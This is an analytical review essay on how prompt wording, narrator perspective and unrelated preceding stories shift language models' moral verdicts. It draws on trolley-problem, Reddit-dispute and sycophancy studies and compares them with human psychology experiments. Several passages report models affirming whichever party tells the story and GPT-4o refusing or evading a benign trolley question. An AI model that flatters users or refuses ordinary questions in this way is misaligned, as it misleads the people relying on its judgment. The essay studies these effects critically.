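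Disagreeing with both "you should" and "you should not" is also coherent when an act is optional. For example, it is false that you should take up the piano and false that you should not. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* allows for this by treating its measure as an upper limit on how far a model endorses the act. But this defence doesn't apply to robbing a store, because that act is wrong rather than optional.

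The open-source models went even higher, to 97%, on statements of the form "They should not" pursue a goal "if it means they must" do the act. This version adds a goal and a condition as well as the "not", so the increase can't be attributed to negation alone.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Tests with the trolley problem show how much a conclusion about a model's ethics can depend on one sentence of the prompt. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models about the switch and footbridge versions of the problem, 1,000 times each. The prompt named the problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did so 99.2% of the time. For pushing the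 man off the footbridge, GPT-4o answered "yes" 0% of the time and o1-mini 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's answers become more utilitarian, favouring whatever does the most good overall, as its capacity grows. They acknowledged that they had not varied the prompt.

In March 2026, Johannes Himmelreich varied the wording of the prompt in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. One version describes the case in full instead of naming it. Another replaces "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?". The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers out of 100 for each version.

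| Model | Case | Original prompt | Case described | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | switch | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | switch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | switch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | switch | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | footbridge | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | footbridge | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | footbridge | 5 | 43 | 9 |

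GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99% is mostly a change from not answering to answering. Under the original prompt, it answered "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17%, refused 21% and gave no clear answer 48%. Himmelreich attributes this to the request for advice, which he thinks triggers the model's safety training.

His own table suggests that this is incomplete. The version that describes the case changes only the opening of the prompt and still asks "Should I pull the lever?", yet GPT-4o answered "yes" every time, so a request for advice doesn't seem to be enough to make it refuse. Perhaps it refuses when the request names a problem without giving any facts, but nobody has tested that.

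Calling an act permissible means that it isn't wrong, while saying that you should do it recommends it. Someone who thinks that you may pull the lever but don't have to might consistently answer "no" to "Should I?" and "yes" when asked whether pulling it is permissible. Strictly speaking, then, a change between the two answers isn't a framing effect as this literature defines one. But the difference in meaning explains little about GPT-4o's answers in the switch case. If GPT-4o thought pulling the lever permissible but not advisable, it would have answered "no" to "Should I?" when the case was described, but it answered "yes" 100 times out of 100.

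The difference in meaning could matter more for GPT-4o-mini on the footbridge, where "yes" rose from 7% to 92%. Read literally, its answers mean that pushing the man is allowed but that you shouldn't do it. But Himmelreich notes that on the switch this model answered "yes" to every version he tried, including one that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers are poor evidence of any position. He didn't put the two questions to people, so his results can't show whether people would answer them more alike.

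A utilitarian thinks that you must pull the lever, but most people who aren't utilitarians think that you may, so a "yes" to the permissibility question doesn't identify a utilitarian. The "99% utilitarian" figure therefore shows 99% agreement with a common opinion. GPT-4o accepted the switch and rejected the push under every complete description, which is the ordinary human pattern and fits the doctrine of double effect as well as any other theory. Himmelreich's conclusion that all four models share a utilitarian default is stronger than this evidence supports.

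His results cast much more doubt on the earlier finding. The contrast that Pfeffer and colleagues reported between reasoning and non-reasoning models in the switch case disappears when the prompt describes the case or asks about permissibility. Even under their own prompt, GPT-4o-mini weakens the contrast, because it said "yes" every time without reasoning first. Part of the finding holds in the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models endorsed the push in 43% and 71% of answers, and the other two models never did. But the highest approval rate in the footbridge table came from a model that doesn't reason. Any conclusion about a model's moral outlook that rests on a single prompt is open to the same doubt.

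The near-unanimous support for pulling the lever seems to conflict with the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, since pulling it is an action and the answer is "yes". But they found that bias on average over 13 dilemmas, so it need not hold in each one, and the trolley problem is so famous that models have probably read the usual answer many times. Experimenters who want to measure omission bias in a model would do better to avoid the trolley problem.

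Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers to the same wording changed between dates. He ran the original switch prompt on 5 March and again on 14 March, with the same model version and settings, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. The rates were stable within each session, so repeating the question on one day would have given a very low noise floor and would not have revealed the change. He suspects that OpenAI changed the safety filters that operate outside the model. The change does not affect his comparison between wordings, because he collected all of those answers on the same day. However, the 16-point drop is larger than some of the wording effects that researchers report from runs on different dates.

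## Retelling the same dispute: verdicts on Reddit conflicts

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually tell the story in their own words and from their own side, then ask who was wrong. They rarely give it two options to choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much the verdict depends on how the story is told. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 forum posts in eleven ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged the originals and the rewrites. Gemini did not judge any posts, because models may favour text they wrote themselves.

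The rewrites fall into three families:

- Surface edits delete one inessential sentence, change a trivial detail, or insert an irrelevant sentence, for instance about the weather.
- Persuasion cues add a sentence for or against the narrator. Three of the six should count against the narrator, such as an admission of having reacted this way before, and three should count in the narrator's favour.
- Point-of-view rewrites retell the whole post. One stays in the first person, drops the Reddit slang and ends with "Am I at fault?" The other describes what "the main person" did.

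Each model judged every original three times, and the majority verdict became the reference. A flip is a verdict on a rewrite that differs from that reference.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and both passed 94 of them overall, but they disagreed about what counts as an unintended change. One flagged 19 rewrites and the other flagged 8, and they both flagged only one of the same rewrites. Most of these changes were minor, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence.

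The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The last three columns come from a smaller sample with a different mix of cases.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Reasons before verdict | Instructions moved | Free-form advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
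| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

### Surface edits and the noise floor

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, and the noise floor was 8.3%, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models are robust to such edits. But the noise floor allows more chances for disagreement, because it is the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous, whereas a changed verdict is one new answer that differs from the majority of three.

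Suppose a model is torn between two verdicts on a post and gives one of them with probability $p$. Then

$$P(\text{three runs not unanimous})=3p(1-p),$$

$$P(\text{new answer differs from majority})=p(1-p)\,[1+4p(1-p)].$$

The second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first, so a comparable noise floor for the four models would be about 3 to 5.5%. Surface edits exceed that floor by a few percentage points. The gap is clearest for GPT-4.1, at 7.3% against a floor of at most 2.6%, while DeepSeek's 8.2% could still be entirely noise.

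Some of the surface edits may also have changed morally relevant details. In a dispute about body image, Gemini deleted the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. At least three also changed their verdict on another post after Gemini added that the day had been unusually warm, which is harder to justify. The researchers chose these examples because they caused flips, and surface edits caused no flips on 59% of the posts. Adding a sentence about the weather is also a milder test than placing an unrelated story before the post, as Shaw and colleagues did.

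### Speaking up for the narrator

Persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts, only about three points more than surface edits. A sentence saying that other people blamed the narrator caused the largest net shift, raising the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts by 4.3 points. That may be sensible, since the opinion of people who know the parties is some evidence.

When the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts rose by 1.9 points, the opposite of what we would expect from a model that flatters its user. The tea dispute is the most striking case. Once the poster made this claim, Claude called the poster "paternalistic" and DeepSeek said that the poster had overstepped by trying to influence the girlfriend's decision. Both explanations cite conduct that was already in the original post, so they can't account for the change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva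 take this as a sign that models write their explanations to fit the verdict. Verdicts on the tea dispute flipped 26 times in all, and 24 of those flips changed whether the poster was to blame.

The researchers suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. That is plausible, but the editing may explain part of the result. They told Gemini to remove any statement that contradicted the one being added, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" before adding a claim that the reaction was justified. Removing the remorse gives a judge a reason to be harsher.

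### A new narrator or new instructions?

The point-of-view rewrites flipped 24.3% of verdicts. The third-person version flipped 27.3% and the first-person version 21.3%. For 37.9% of the posts, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but flipped under a point-of-view rewrite.

The first-person version keeps the poster as narrator but changes the vocabulary, and the models also received different instructions with it. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and asked for one of its acronyms. For the first-person rewrites, it asked about an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "at fault" and "not at fault". For the third-person rewrites, it asked about "the main person" and offered another set of labels. About 21% of verdicts flipped while the narrator stayed the same, and changing the narrator added about six points. Flips don't simply add up, because a second change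 can undo the first, but six points is probably a better estimate of the narrator's effect than 24.3.

The choice of term can also affect the verdict. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but may not be an asshole, so a model that applies both terms carefully could give different verdicts without being inconsistent.

There is a good argument that a change of narrator matters morally, or at least for what a judge should believe. A first-person account comes from an interested party who chose what to include, so a judge should discount it a little and trust the same events more when a neutral narrator reports them. If so, the main person should be judged more favorably when the story is told in the third person.

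When a shift in point of view changed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,852 flips went towards blame and 1,254 towards clearing the narrator. The difference is about 2.6% of all point-of-view judgments. This suggests that models give some benefit of the doubt to a narrator who speaks to them directly, although the new labels may have contributed. That benefit of the doubt can't explain most of the flips, because so many of them cancelled out.

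Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that models express more confidence in the third person, and they worry about the authority this gives the advice. The shift is tiny, at 0.082 words per 100. The explanations average about 90 words, so a typical reader would have to read about 13 of them to encounter one fewer hedge or one additional confident word.

### Which verdicts flip

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. "No one at fault" flipped in 54.0% of cases and "everyone at fault" in 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other party at fault". The exact rates are doubtful because they don't fit the study's overall rate of 12.4%. "Other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so the rest would have to flip about 17% of the time to produce that overall rate, and all three of their published rates are much higher. Another passage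 gives 30.2% for "no one at fault". Verdicts against the other party still seem to have been the most stable.

Of the flips caused by the rewrites, 58% (about 7% of all judgments) changed whether the narrator was to blame. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, which rarely used the intermediate verdicts.

Flips were also more common on posts where a model was unsure to begin with. To measure uncertainty, the researchers asked each model 15 times about 200 posts and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts,

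$$\text{NE}=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict and 1 when it spreads its answers evenly over all five. A model that gives one verdict two thirds of the time and another one third of the time scores 0.40. The fitted flip rates were 15 to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55% at 0.40.

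Repetition alone could produce the flip rate at high entropy, even if rewrites don't easily sway a model that is close to the boundary between two verdicts. A model with a two-to-one split would give different answers to the same prompt 44% of the time, because $2\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac13=\tfrac49$. A rewrite that completely reversed the model's leaning would raise the rate only to 56%. In uncertain cases, the flip rate therefore hardly distinguishes a rewrite with no effect from one with a large effect. The cases where the model was nearly certain are stronger evidence of sensitivity, because repetition would flip only about 3% of them and the rewrites flipped at least 15%.

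Huang and Zhang's pushback experiment is more informative about contested cases, because pushback still had a larger effect on those cases after the researchers subtracted the flips due to repetition. But their users pushed in one direction, and a neutral retelling may work differently.

### Changing how the verdict is asked for

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then varied how they asked for verdicts. Requiring the models to give their reasons before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts, and moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the same prompt was repeated, yet moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude's.

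The researchers say that protocol matters more than anything else they tested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they ran the protocol tests on a sample in which GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. "Other party at fault", the steadiest verdict, made up a quarter of that sample but more than half of the full collection, so protocol changes would probably flip fewer verdicts on an ordinary mix of posts. Protocol is also hard to separate from point of view, because the point-of-view rewrites came with their own instructions and labels.

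The effect is clearest in free-form advice, where the models received only the post and no instructions. Their verdict differed from the original one 55% of the time. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the replies contained no verdict.

Some of that fall may come from the researchers' use of GPT-4.1-mini to sort the replies. In a set of test replies, it found no verdict in 40%, while human readers found none in 15 to 19%. But even if every reply without a verdict had blamed the narrator, the total would be 30.2%, eight points below the original figure.

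A classifier could also mistake a warm tone for approval. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a model make forum comments that blamed the poster sound more understanding. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but standard measures of "social sycophancy" (excessive protection of a user's self-image) scored the rewrites as more sycophantic. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva guarded against this by telling the classifier to count a sympathetic reply as blame if it criticised only the narrator. The classifier also agreed well with people on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. The leniency of free-form advice is therefore probably real, though smaller than the fourfold drop suggests.

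#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a dilemma before answering, might be less sensitive to how someone asks for the verdict. To test this, the researchers compared four of them with standard models from the same companies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model reached the same verdict under the three protocols that asked for a fixed label.

| Standard model | Same verdict | Reasoning model | Same verdict |
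|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.6 | DeepSeek R1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6 | QwQ-32B | 64.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | o3-mini | 78.4 |

Only the Claude pair and the DeepSeek pair are each built on a single underlying model, and reasoning added 1.4 points in the first and 2.7 in the second. The larger gain for o3-mini may come from other differences between the two OpenAI models.

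The researchers classed 58% of the reasoning texts as committing early, meaning that the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before it had weighed both parties. Verdicts were less consistent when the model later re-checked its reasoning. They agreed across the three protocols 37.9% of the time when it had re-checked under all three, and 76.2% of the time when it never had. Models probably re-check more on hard cases, where verdicts vary anyway, so these figures don't show that re-checking does harm.

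### Siding with whoever tells the story

A different test keeps the instructions fixed and changes which party tells the story. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 1,591 posts from the other party's side, choosing posts where readers had judged the original poster not at fault. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then had to answer either "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole" to each version. On average, they answered "Not the Asshole" to both versions in 48% of pairs.

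Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that models affirm whichever side the user is on, but general leniency would produce the same figure. A model that ignored the story and answered "Not the Asshole" 69% of the time would clear both narrators in 48% of pairs ($0.69^2\approx0.48$). The distinction matters less to the users, since either way both parties come away believing they were right.

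A model that clears both sides of a dispute isn't always inconsistent. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) quotes two versions of one dispute. In the first, a 15-year-old asks about getting angry with their mother, who went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the second, the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night" with colleagues. Someone could reasonably think that the teenager is entitled to be annoyed and the mother is entitled to go out. The forum has a verdict for this, "No Assholes Here", but the test didn't offer it as an option. The retelling also favoured the mother, since drinks at a bar became a night that she badly needed.

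This loss of detail seems to be common. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful flips lowered the rate of siding with both narrators by 13 points, but the rate remained substantial.

Cheng and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that people would endorse only one side, whatever their morals. The forum's readers judged only the original posts. If the wrongdoers had posted their own accounts, some would probably have won readers over, because readers hear only one side too.

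Wang found that DeepSeek R1 cleared both narrators 49% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. This benefit from reasoning is larger than the 2.7 points in the protocol comparison, but the two results are compatible because reasoning could make a model stricter with narrators without making its verdicts more consistent across protocols.

Newer models show the same behaviour, but how often depends on whether people use them through a chat interface or an API. Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of the pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both through the companies' public chat interfaces and through their APIs, which programmers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in 43.0% through the chat interface. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat interface than through the API.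 Random variation doesn't explain these gaps, because three repeated runs in the chat interfaces gave the same classification 91.4% of the time.

Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but that can't easily explain a difference between two products of the same company. Hidden instructions or filters in the chat interface seem more likely, though the study couldn't identify them. Most results on models' moral verdicts come from APIs, so they may not match what ordinary users see.

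### "You" and "Jim"

People judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching someone else do it, which psychologists call the actor–observer effect. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether professional philosophers show it too.

Their first case comes from the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams. A captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers a visiting botanist the "privilege" of killing one of them, in which case the others will go free. The visitor was "you" for half the participants and a man called Jim for the other half. Participants said whether the visitor is morally obliged to shoot. In the second case, the switch version of the trolley problem, the question was whether "you" or "John" may throw the switch. The undergraduates' answers in this case come from an earlier experiment by Nadelhoffer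 and Feltz. The table gives the percentage who answered "yes".

| Question | Group | "You" | "Jim" or "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliged to shoot one villager? | Undergraduates | 19 | 53 |
| | Philosophers | 36 | 9 |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | Undergraduates | 65 | 90 |
| | Philosophers | 89 | 64 |

Undergraduates were more willing to say that someone else must or may kill to save the others, while philosophers were more willing to say it of themselves. An experimenter who tested equal numbers of undergraduates and philosophers on the first case would find 28% for "you" and 31% for "Jim", and might conclude that the wording makes no difference.

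Each gap corresponds to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.8 to 1.0, which is large. But the samples were small (40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers for the first case, 49 philosophers for the second), so the true effects could be much smaller. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that Tobia, Chapman and Stich replicated the result in 2013, again with effects of similar size in opposite directions.

Tobia and colleagues argue that the change of person can't be morally relevant, since almost no moral theory permits an act only to you. They consider the objection that the wording might correspond to something relevant. For example, philosophers might think that they would act from better motives than Jim. Tobia and colleagues reply that anyone defending the philosophers would have to show both that philosophers believe this about themselves and that it is true. That reply seems right, and it makes the philosophers'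 answers look biased.

The argument doesn't carry over to the Reddit posts. In the villagers case, the facts are fixed and only the person who acts changes, but the narrator of a Reddit post is also the source of the facts, and it can be reasonable to trust one source more than another. The closest counterpart for models is in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), where GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick changed their moral scores when asked to imagine being the narrator of a dilemma or the narrator's opponent.

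Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had no human control group, so nobody knows whether 24% is a high flip rate for a retold dispute. People judging the same posts might flip less often, because they would recognise the same story in different words, or more often, because they would be warier of a narrator who sounds sure of being right. Experimenters could test this by giving one group of readers the original posts and another the third-person versions, and asking both the same question with the same five verdicts.

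## Irrelevant stories and moods before a moral question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the text of the dispute, while other experimenters keep the case the same and change what comes just before it, such as a smell, a noise or a short story about something unpleasant. The experiments on models test a hypothesis from social psychology, where a few studies from the 1970s to the 1990s seemed to show that trivial events make people noticeably kinder or less kind.

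Those studies supply much of the evidence for situationism, the view that small features of a situation explain behaviour better than stable character traits do. This view threatens virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle in which people act well because they have traits such as generosity. If finding a coin makes almost everyone helpful, and not finding one makes almost everyone unhelpful, then a greedy person who finds the coin will probably help and a caring person who doesn't probably won't. Defenders of character reply that the experiments are unsound, or that virtue is a difficult skill that few people master, so most people can be expected not to show it. The situationist argument needs large effects, because if a coin raised helping by only a few percentage points, character could still explain much of people's behaviour.

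### Helping a stranger

The coin comes from a 1972 experiment by Isen and Levin, who left a dime in the return slot of some public telephones and had a stranger drop an armful of papers near each caller. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing. Converted from the odds ratio, that is a Cohen's d of about 2.8, more than twice the effect in the original disease problem. An effect that large in only 41 people should make readers cautious. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) called the result important "if replicated".

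Levin and Isen reported a related experiment in 1975, in which people who had found a dime were more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have lost. FORRT, an academic network, keeps an online atlas of replication attempts. Its *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* lists one attempt to repeat the letter experiment, by Weyant and Clark in 1976, which failed. The atlas's list for the decade, *Studies published in the 1970s*, doesn't include the experiment with the dropped papers, so the atlas has no replication of it on record.

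*The Sweet Smell of... Helping* (Baron, 1997) is the study of smells that inspired the work on models. Baron's assistants stood in a large shopping mall and either dropped a pen or asked passers-by of their own sex for change for a dollar. People helped significantly more often near the smell of baking cookies or roasting coffee than in places without a pleasant smell, and they reported being in a better mood. In a second study, Baron varied whether people rated their mood before or after the chance to help. The order made no difference, and he found some evidence that the better mood increased helping.

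Baron couldn't assign people at random to parts of the mall, so the people near the bakery may have differed from the people near the clothes shops. For example, someone about to buy a cinnamon roll may be in less of a hurry. He tried to limit this problem by matching the locations for the number of pedestrians, the mix of nearby shops, the lighting and the distance from the entrances, according to a passage from his article quoted in *The Cinnabon Effect Confirmed* (2012), a post on the smell blog First Nerve. The people who chose to walk past the matched locations could still have differed.

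The apparent replication is very weak evidence. In 2012, the French marketing researcher Nicolas Guéguen reported that about three quarters of people in a French mall helped someone who had dropped a glove outside a bakery or pastry shop, compared with about half outside a shop without a smell. Nick Brown and James Heathers later found implausible methods and odd statistical patterns in a series of his papers, including this one, though they did not allege fraud. The blog First Nerve, which had welcomed the finding, added a caveat in *Did Nicolas Guéguen Really Replicate the Cinnabon Effect?* (2019). A journal retracted five of his other papers in February 2025, and Brown says in Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) that the problem affects dozens of Guéguen's papers. That leaves Baron's two studies, which one researcher ran in similar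 conditions.

The evidence on noise is somewhat better. Mathews and Canon (1975), in *Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior*, ran one experiment in a laboratory and another on a street. In the laboratory, 52 men waited one at a time beside an accomplice, who then got up and dropped his books and papers. The share of men who helped was 72% with ordinary background noise, 67% with moderate white noise, and 37% with loud white noise (85 decibels). The difference between the three groups was not quite statistically significant, but the downward trend was significant.

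As each of 80 men walked past on the street, an accomplice dropped books from an overloaded box. In half the trials, a second accomplice nearby ran a lawnmower without its muffler. The man with the box also wore a full-length cast on one arm in half the trials. The table gives the percentage who helped, with 20 men in each of the four conditions.

| | Quiet street | Lawnmower running |
|---|---|---|
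| No cast | 20 | 10 |
| Arm in a cast | 80 | 15 |

Overall, 50% of people helped in the quiet and 12.5% helped with the lawnmower running (d ≈ 1.1). The noise mattered mostly when the man visibly needed help. Mathews and Canon suggest that noise narrows attention, so people notice what they are doing but miss details such as the cast. They don't think people failed to help just because they wanted to escape the noise, since the men in the laboratory had to stay in the noisy room whether or not they helped. They couldn't rule out that noise worsened people's moods. The accomplices also knew when the noise was on, although they hadn't been told the hypothesis.

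Other researchers also found less helping in noise, including Sherrod and Downs in a laboratory in 1974 and Moser outside the laboratory in 1988. If noise reduces helping by narrowing attention, these experiments have little to do with moral judgment. A man who doesn't notice the cast doesn't know that the stranger is injured, and he may value helping injured people as much as he did before the noise. The lawnmower experiment would then be poor evidence that moral character is unstable.

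### Disgust and severity

Many psychologists have claimed that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a foul smell or taste, makes people condemn acts more harshly. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin collected every study they could find, published or not, that induced disgust before or during a moral judgment. The pooled effect across the 50 studies was d = 0.11, about the difference between 50% and 55% of people condemning an act. The effect was strongest when the disgust came from a taste or a smell.

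Correcting for publication bias lowered the estimate from 0.11 to −0.01. Such corrections are uncertain, but even the uncorrected estimate was small. In McDonald and colleagues' collection, by contrast, a little under half of the valence-framing effect remained after correction. Landy and Goodwin add that common confounds make 0.11 an upper bound. For instance, a bad smell may annoy people as well as disgust them, and then some of the extra severity of their judgments is due to annoyance. Landy and Goodwin advise against strong claims that feelings cause moral judgments.

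It is no longer established that people judge more severely in a disgusting room. Disgust could still affect particular people or judgments of particular acts, since an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. The evidence from the helping experiments is also unsettled. One replication failed, another is unreliable, and the results on noise are better but old. If an unpleasant story makes a model judge more harshly, that doesn't show that the model has copied a well-documented human weakness.

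### Sixty distractors

Shaw and colleagues nevertheless start from this literature, without taking a side in the debate about character. As distractors, they used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories from a database of short texts that readers had rated for emotional tone. They chose 30 photographs in the same way from a set of rated images, and rewrote the stories so that everything happens to "you".

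One pleasant story describes a slow Saturday breakfast with a newspaper, and a neutral one describes brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve while you are waiting for a friend at a train station. The stories average 941 characters, about the length of a long paragraph.

The researchers placed each story before moral questions of three kinds:

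- In the forced-choice dilemmas from MoralChoice, the story came first, followed by the word "Later" and the dilemma. The model had to say which of two actions it would take.
- For 500 everyday acts from a collection called Norm Bank, the model had to answer that the act was good, acceptable or wrong.
- For 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the model gave one of the forum's five verdicts and a short explanation.

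In the Norm Bank and Reddit experiments, the story went into the system prompt because it was about "you", while the model was judging someone else.

The study tested three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and GPT-4.1, a much more capable commercial model. All four were at least a year old when the study appeared, and none reasoned before answering in the main experiments. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each model gave to the better action in MoralChoice's clear cases. The last two columns split the total change into the effect of adding any story and the effect of making the story unpleasant.

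| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story | Effect of adding a neutral story | Further effect of unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 | −20.5 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 | +0.8 | −12.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Shaw and colleagues highlight shifts of "over 30%", which refers to Llama, whose probability fell by 29.7 percentage points, or 31% of its starting value. Neutral stories, about things like a hairbrush, produced about 70% of that fall, and pleasant stories lowered the probability to 74.7%. The reported shift therefore mostly measures how badly a small model handles a paragraph of unrelated text. Qwen is a better example of a model that responds to emotional tone, because unpleasant stories lowered its probability and neutral and pleasant ones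 did not.

#### Losing the thread

Llama's fall doesn't have to mean that it came to prefer cheating or abandoning accident victims. The scores are averages over both orders of the options, so a model that loses track of the dilemma and picks by position scores 50%. If Llama did this in a share $s$ of cases and otherwise answered as before, then with neutral stories

$$96.2\,(1-s)+50\,s=75.7,$$

which gives $s\approx0.44$. The ambiguous cases fit this reading. There Llama began at 56.1% and ended at 52.3% with neutral stories and 51.2% with unpleasant ones, drifting towards 50% from a starting point that was already close to it.

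A model that has lost track of the question tends to pick the same letter in both orders of the options, but if the story has made it less moral, it picks the worse action in both. The published averages combine the two orders, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

In ambiguous cases, the other three models also moved less than in clear ones, or by about the same small amount. Unpleasant stories lowered Qwen's probability of following the moral rule by 2.5 points compared with no story, and Gemma's and GPT-4.1's by about one point each. Huang and Zhang found the reverse with users who push back, who had much more influence on contested cases. A model that gives one action a 98% probability has more room to fall than one that gives it about 60%.

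#### GPT-4.1 and the question of significance

Unpleasant stories had little effect on GPT-4.1. In ambiguous cases, its results did not differ significantly from those with no story. In clear cases, the probability of the worse action rose from 0.18% to 1.25%, which is a sevenfold increase but only about one percentage point. The increase would be worth knowing about for a system that makes a million such choices, but it is far from showing that the model's values are unstable.

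Many of the tiny differences in the study, including GPT-4.1's one-point difference, are highly statistically significant. But with ten stories of each kind and hundreds of dilemmas, each comparison rests on thousands of pairs, and with that much data almost any difference will be significant. The statistical model also allowed for variation between dilemmas but not between stories. The results are good evidence about these ten unpleasant stories but weaker evidence about unpleasant stories in general, since one or two vivid ones, such as the drunk at the station, could have produced most of an average shift.

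The wording of the task may also have contributed to the effect. The prompt described what had just happened to "you" and then asked what "you" would do. A language model can treat that as a request to continue the story, and characters who have had a nasty experience often behave badly afterwards. One of Qwen's reasoning texts suggests this happened. After a distractor about a messy roommate, the model wrote that the user might be "in a bad mood" because of it. Shaw and colleagues note that the model was estimating what someone was likely to do. If so, some of the shift is a prediction about a character rather than a change in what the model would call right. Asking which action is morally better, with the same stories, would help to separate the two.

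### Judging other people after an unpleasant story

The Norm Bank and Reddit questions do ask for a judgment of someone else. The table's first three columns of figures give the share of "It's wrong" answers on Norm Bank, and the last three give the share of Reddit verdicts that blame the narrator, alone or with the other party.

| Model | Wrong, no story | Wrong, neutral | Wrong, unpleasant | Narrator blamed, no story | Narrator blamed, neutral | Narrator blamed, unpleasant |
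|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33 | 35 | 50 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78 | 79 | 83 | 49 | 40 | 35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | 17 | 33 | 52 | 26 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

On Norm Bank, the small models became harsher after unpleasant stories, and for Gemma and Qwen most of the change came from the stories' unpleasantness. This is the clearest evidence in the study that emotional tone affects a model's verdicts. The acts average only 57 characters, so each story was more than 16 times as long as the act it preceded. GPT-4.1, by contrast, was harsher after any story, and more so after a neutral one than an unpleasant one, which no theory about bad moods predicts.

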